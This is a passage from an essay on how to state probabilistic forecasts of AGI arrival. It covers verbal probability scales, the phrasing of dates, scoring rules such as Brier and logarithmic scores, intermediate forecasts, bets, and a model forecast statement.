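Kent wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose chances nobody can estimate, to alert readers to make contingency plans. Brockman's testimony in 2018 fits this rule quite well, since he said the next five years were in a fog. But Kent also complained about analysts who use such words to avoid an estimate that is difficult but not impossible. Thousands of people have now given probabilities for AGI. They disagree widely, but even "somewhere between 2 and 20 percent" is more informative than "possible".

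The scales can make a chance of AGI sound less important than it is. Kent noticed that calling a 30 percent chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound negligible, even though it is highly significant. In the table, Ben's estimate likewise becomes "unlikely", although he considers it alarming.

Readers often don't interpret the terms as the scales intend, either. The UK defines "realistic possibility" as a 40 to 50 percent chance, but Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that interpretations of this phrase varied the most in a quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports with no guide, with a table of meanings to consult, or with the numbers next to the words. People came closest to the official meaning when the numbers were in the sentence. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser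 and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Teigen counts these researchers among those who recommend giving words and numbers together.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* goes further. It tells staff never to turn a numerical probability into words, and to state the more likely outcome, so that a 5 percent chance that something will happen becomes 95 percent certainty that it won't. Ben would then have to say he is 80 percent certain that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2031. That is accurate, but it would reassure the people he wants to warn. He can avoid this by also giving the 20 percent chance that it will arrive by then.

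### A phrase, a year or several dates

Suppose Ben's full forecast is a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2031, 50 percent by 2045 and 80 percent by 2090. He could state it in several ways.

| Format | Ben's version | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bare phrase | "We can't rule out AGI by 2031." | Anna could say it too |
| One year | "I expect AGI in 2045." | Hides the one in five chance by 2031 |
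| Three dates | "20 percent by 2031, 50 by 2045, 80 by 2090." | Many listeners find it hard to follow |
| Ord's sentence | "I can't rule it out before 2032, and it will probably come before 2050." | The first half has no minimum |
| Ord's sentence with a number | "There's a one in five chance before 2032, and it will probably come before 2050." | Leaves out the late dates |

The reader who asked Ord for advice had been telling friends that AI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and most of them found this too vague to be useful. Another reader suggested giving the 25, 50 and 75 percent dates, because American colleges report their students' test scores in a similar way and families seem to understand them. The first reader thought a third number would only add confusion for more than nine in ten friends.

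Ord's sentence is a good compromise because it gives an early and a late date and makes clear that they are not equally likely. Replacing "can't rule out" with "one in five" makes the sentence no harder to say, and Anna can no longer agree with it. Three dates are better for a written forecast, which people can reread.

The definition of AGI has to be in the same sentence as the number. The 2007 US intelligence estimate opened by saying that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", and a footnote explained that this did not include Iran's declared civil uranium enrichment, which was the main target of US policy. According to Treverton, the footnote was overlooked in the furore that followed, and many people took the estimate to weaken the case for sanctions. If a forecast said "AGI by 2031" and defined AGI in a footnote, by reference to 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, readers would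 probably miss the definition too.

### Warnings that usually come to nothing

The participant who worried in 2018 about the reputation of AI safety suggested that people instead talk about a significant chance of AGI in 20 or 30 years, and say that work should start now because making it safe might take that long. This would be honest if they believed it, but it wouldn't help an official who needed to know about the next ten years and might take silence about that period to mean there was nothing to worry about.

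The same worry came up over *AI 2027*. A reader of Ord's essay feared that after 2027 the public would conclude that "those tech-bro idiots" are always wrong, and thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. One of its co-authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and saw nothing wrong with choosing a year roughly between the 15 and 85 percent dates if the authors are open about it. Another reader pointed out that prudence could equally mean warning people about a serious risk that may come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

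The authors were open about their probabilities, but the title includes only a year, and far more people will remember the title than the probabilities. Someone who warns of an event with a 20 percent chance should expect to look wrong four times out of five. The best protection is to say in the original warning that there is an 80 percent chance the event won't happen, so that critics can find that estimate later.

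Speakers can't stop other people from ignoring the uncertainty in an estimate, but I think they should still state it, because leaving it out also misleads those who would have listened carefully. In another online discussion, one participant argued that the public will hear "there's a good chance AGI is near" as "AGI is near" whatever the speaker does, so the speaker may as well say the simpler thing. Another replied, I think correctly, that some listeners can tell the difference, that they are the most important ones to convince, and that they will distrust anyone who pretends to know the date.

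Forecasters don't always benefit from giving a number, though. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments on how credible forecasters seem once the outcome is known. When forecasters had called an event improbable, a number hurt their credibility less than words did if the event happened, but words were better for their credibility if it didn't. Ben thinks AGI probably won't arrive by the end of 2031, so he has a small selfish reason to use words instead of a number.

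### Is a 2 percent claim unfalsifiable?

A sceptic in the discussion of Chappell's argument objected that nobody can falsify a claim that AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If the ten years pass without AGI, people who said 2, 20 or even 60 percent can all claim they were right.

A single outcome can't prove a probability forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0 or 100 percent. This applies to a sceptic's 1 in 50,000 too. Forecasters can still measure how well a forecast did by using scoring rules. The most common is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04 if AGI doesn't arrive and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if it does. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability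 that the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Forecast | Brier score, no AGI | Brier score, AGI | Log score, no AGI | Log score, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 0.000004 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| 2 percent | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 20 percent | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 60 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, a forecaster who gave it a 2 percent chance did only slightly better than one who gave it 20 percent. The first had given that outcome a 98 percent chance and the second 80 percent, so the Bayes factor is about 1.2 in favor of the first. If AGI does arrive, the Bayes factor is 10 in favor of the second. It would be 10,000 if the first forecaster had said 1 in 50,000. A very low estimate is therefore easier to discredit than a higher one, but only if AGI arrives.

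The Brier score is poorly suited to comparing forecasts of very low probabilities. If AGI arrives, a forecast of 0.2 percent scores 0.996 and a forecast of 2 percent scores 0.960, which are nearly the same even though the second forecast was ten times as high. The logarithmic score separates them clearly, at 6.2 and 3.9.

Both rules reward honesty on average. If Ben believes 20 percent and announces *p*, he should expect a Brier score of

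0.16 + (*p* − 0.2)²,

which is lowest when *p* is 0.2. If he announces 2 percent to protect his reputation, his expected score gets worse, rising from 0.16 to about 0.19. But four times out of five AGI won't arrive, and he will score 0.0004 instead of 0.04. A forecaster whom people will judge only once, on AGI alone, can therefore expect to look better by understating the chance. So the sceptic has a point about single forecasts, and the remedy is to judge people on more than one.

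### Forecasts that come due sooner

Suppose two people disagree about twenty unrelated events, and one gives each a 2 percent chance while the other gives each 20 percent. If none of them happens, the Bayes factor in favour of the first person is

(0.98 ÷ 0.8)²⁰ ≈ 58,

compared with 1.2 for a single event. Forecasts about AI are not unrelated, so twenty benchmarks are worth far fewer than twenty independent tests. A list that also covers company revenue, employment and work that takes judgement is better than twenty mathematics scores.

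Intermediate forecasts are most useful when the two sides disagree on them. In November 2026 METR's staff found that none of the tests of AI that models had designed for them were useful. Ben might give a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 the staff will find at least half of such tests useful, and Anna 30 percent. If that happens, Ben's Brier score is 0.16 and Anna's is 0.49. If it doesn't, Ben's is 0.36 and Anna's is 0.09.

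They should also write down how each result would change their estimates for AGI by the end of 2031. Ben might go to 30 percent after a success and 5 percent after a failure, which is consistent with his current estimates because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20. If Anna would go only to 0.5 percent after a success, the ability being tested is not the one she thinks AI is missing. Ben should then ask her for a result that would change her mind.

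A bet makes both of them take the wording seriously. Anna could give Ben 100 dollars now, and Ben could repay 110 plus interest at the end of 2031 unless AGI has arrived. Ignoring interest, Ben expects to repay 88 dollars and Anna expects to receive 109.78, so both think the bet is good. Ben gets his money first because after AGI it may be worth little to him or be hard to collect. If Anna refuses, her real estimate may be higher than 0.2 percent, though she may just not want to lend Ben money for five years. Bets on the 2028 forecast have fewer of these problems.

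### A model statement

ODNI asks analysts to explain how a judgement differs from their previous one and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change it. Ben could do both in a statement like this:

> There is a 20 percent chance that by 31 December 2031 a developer will have publicly demonstrated a single AI system able to do 90 percent of the knowledge-work jobs that existed in 2026. Anna and I have chosen a panel to decide whether this has happened. My figure allows for the chance that a war or a pause prevents it. I think it is about as likely as not that present methods can do this without a fundamental new idea. If they can, I give them a 40 percent chance of doing it in time, because the length of the tasks AI can finish has been doubling every few months. My main doubt is that models are still poor at work that takes judgement. A year ago I said 10 percent. I have doubled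 that mainly because the share of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index that AI agents completed rose from 2.5 percent to 41 percent. I give a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 METR's staff will find useful at least half of the AI tests that models design for them. If they do, I will raise my 20 percent to about 30. If they don't, I will lower it to about 5. If METR doesn't repeat the exercise, this forecast is void, and Anna and I will agree on another. I will publish my estimate every December, even if it hasn't changed.
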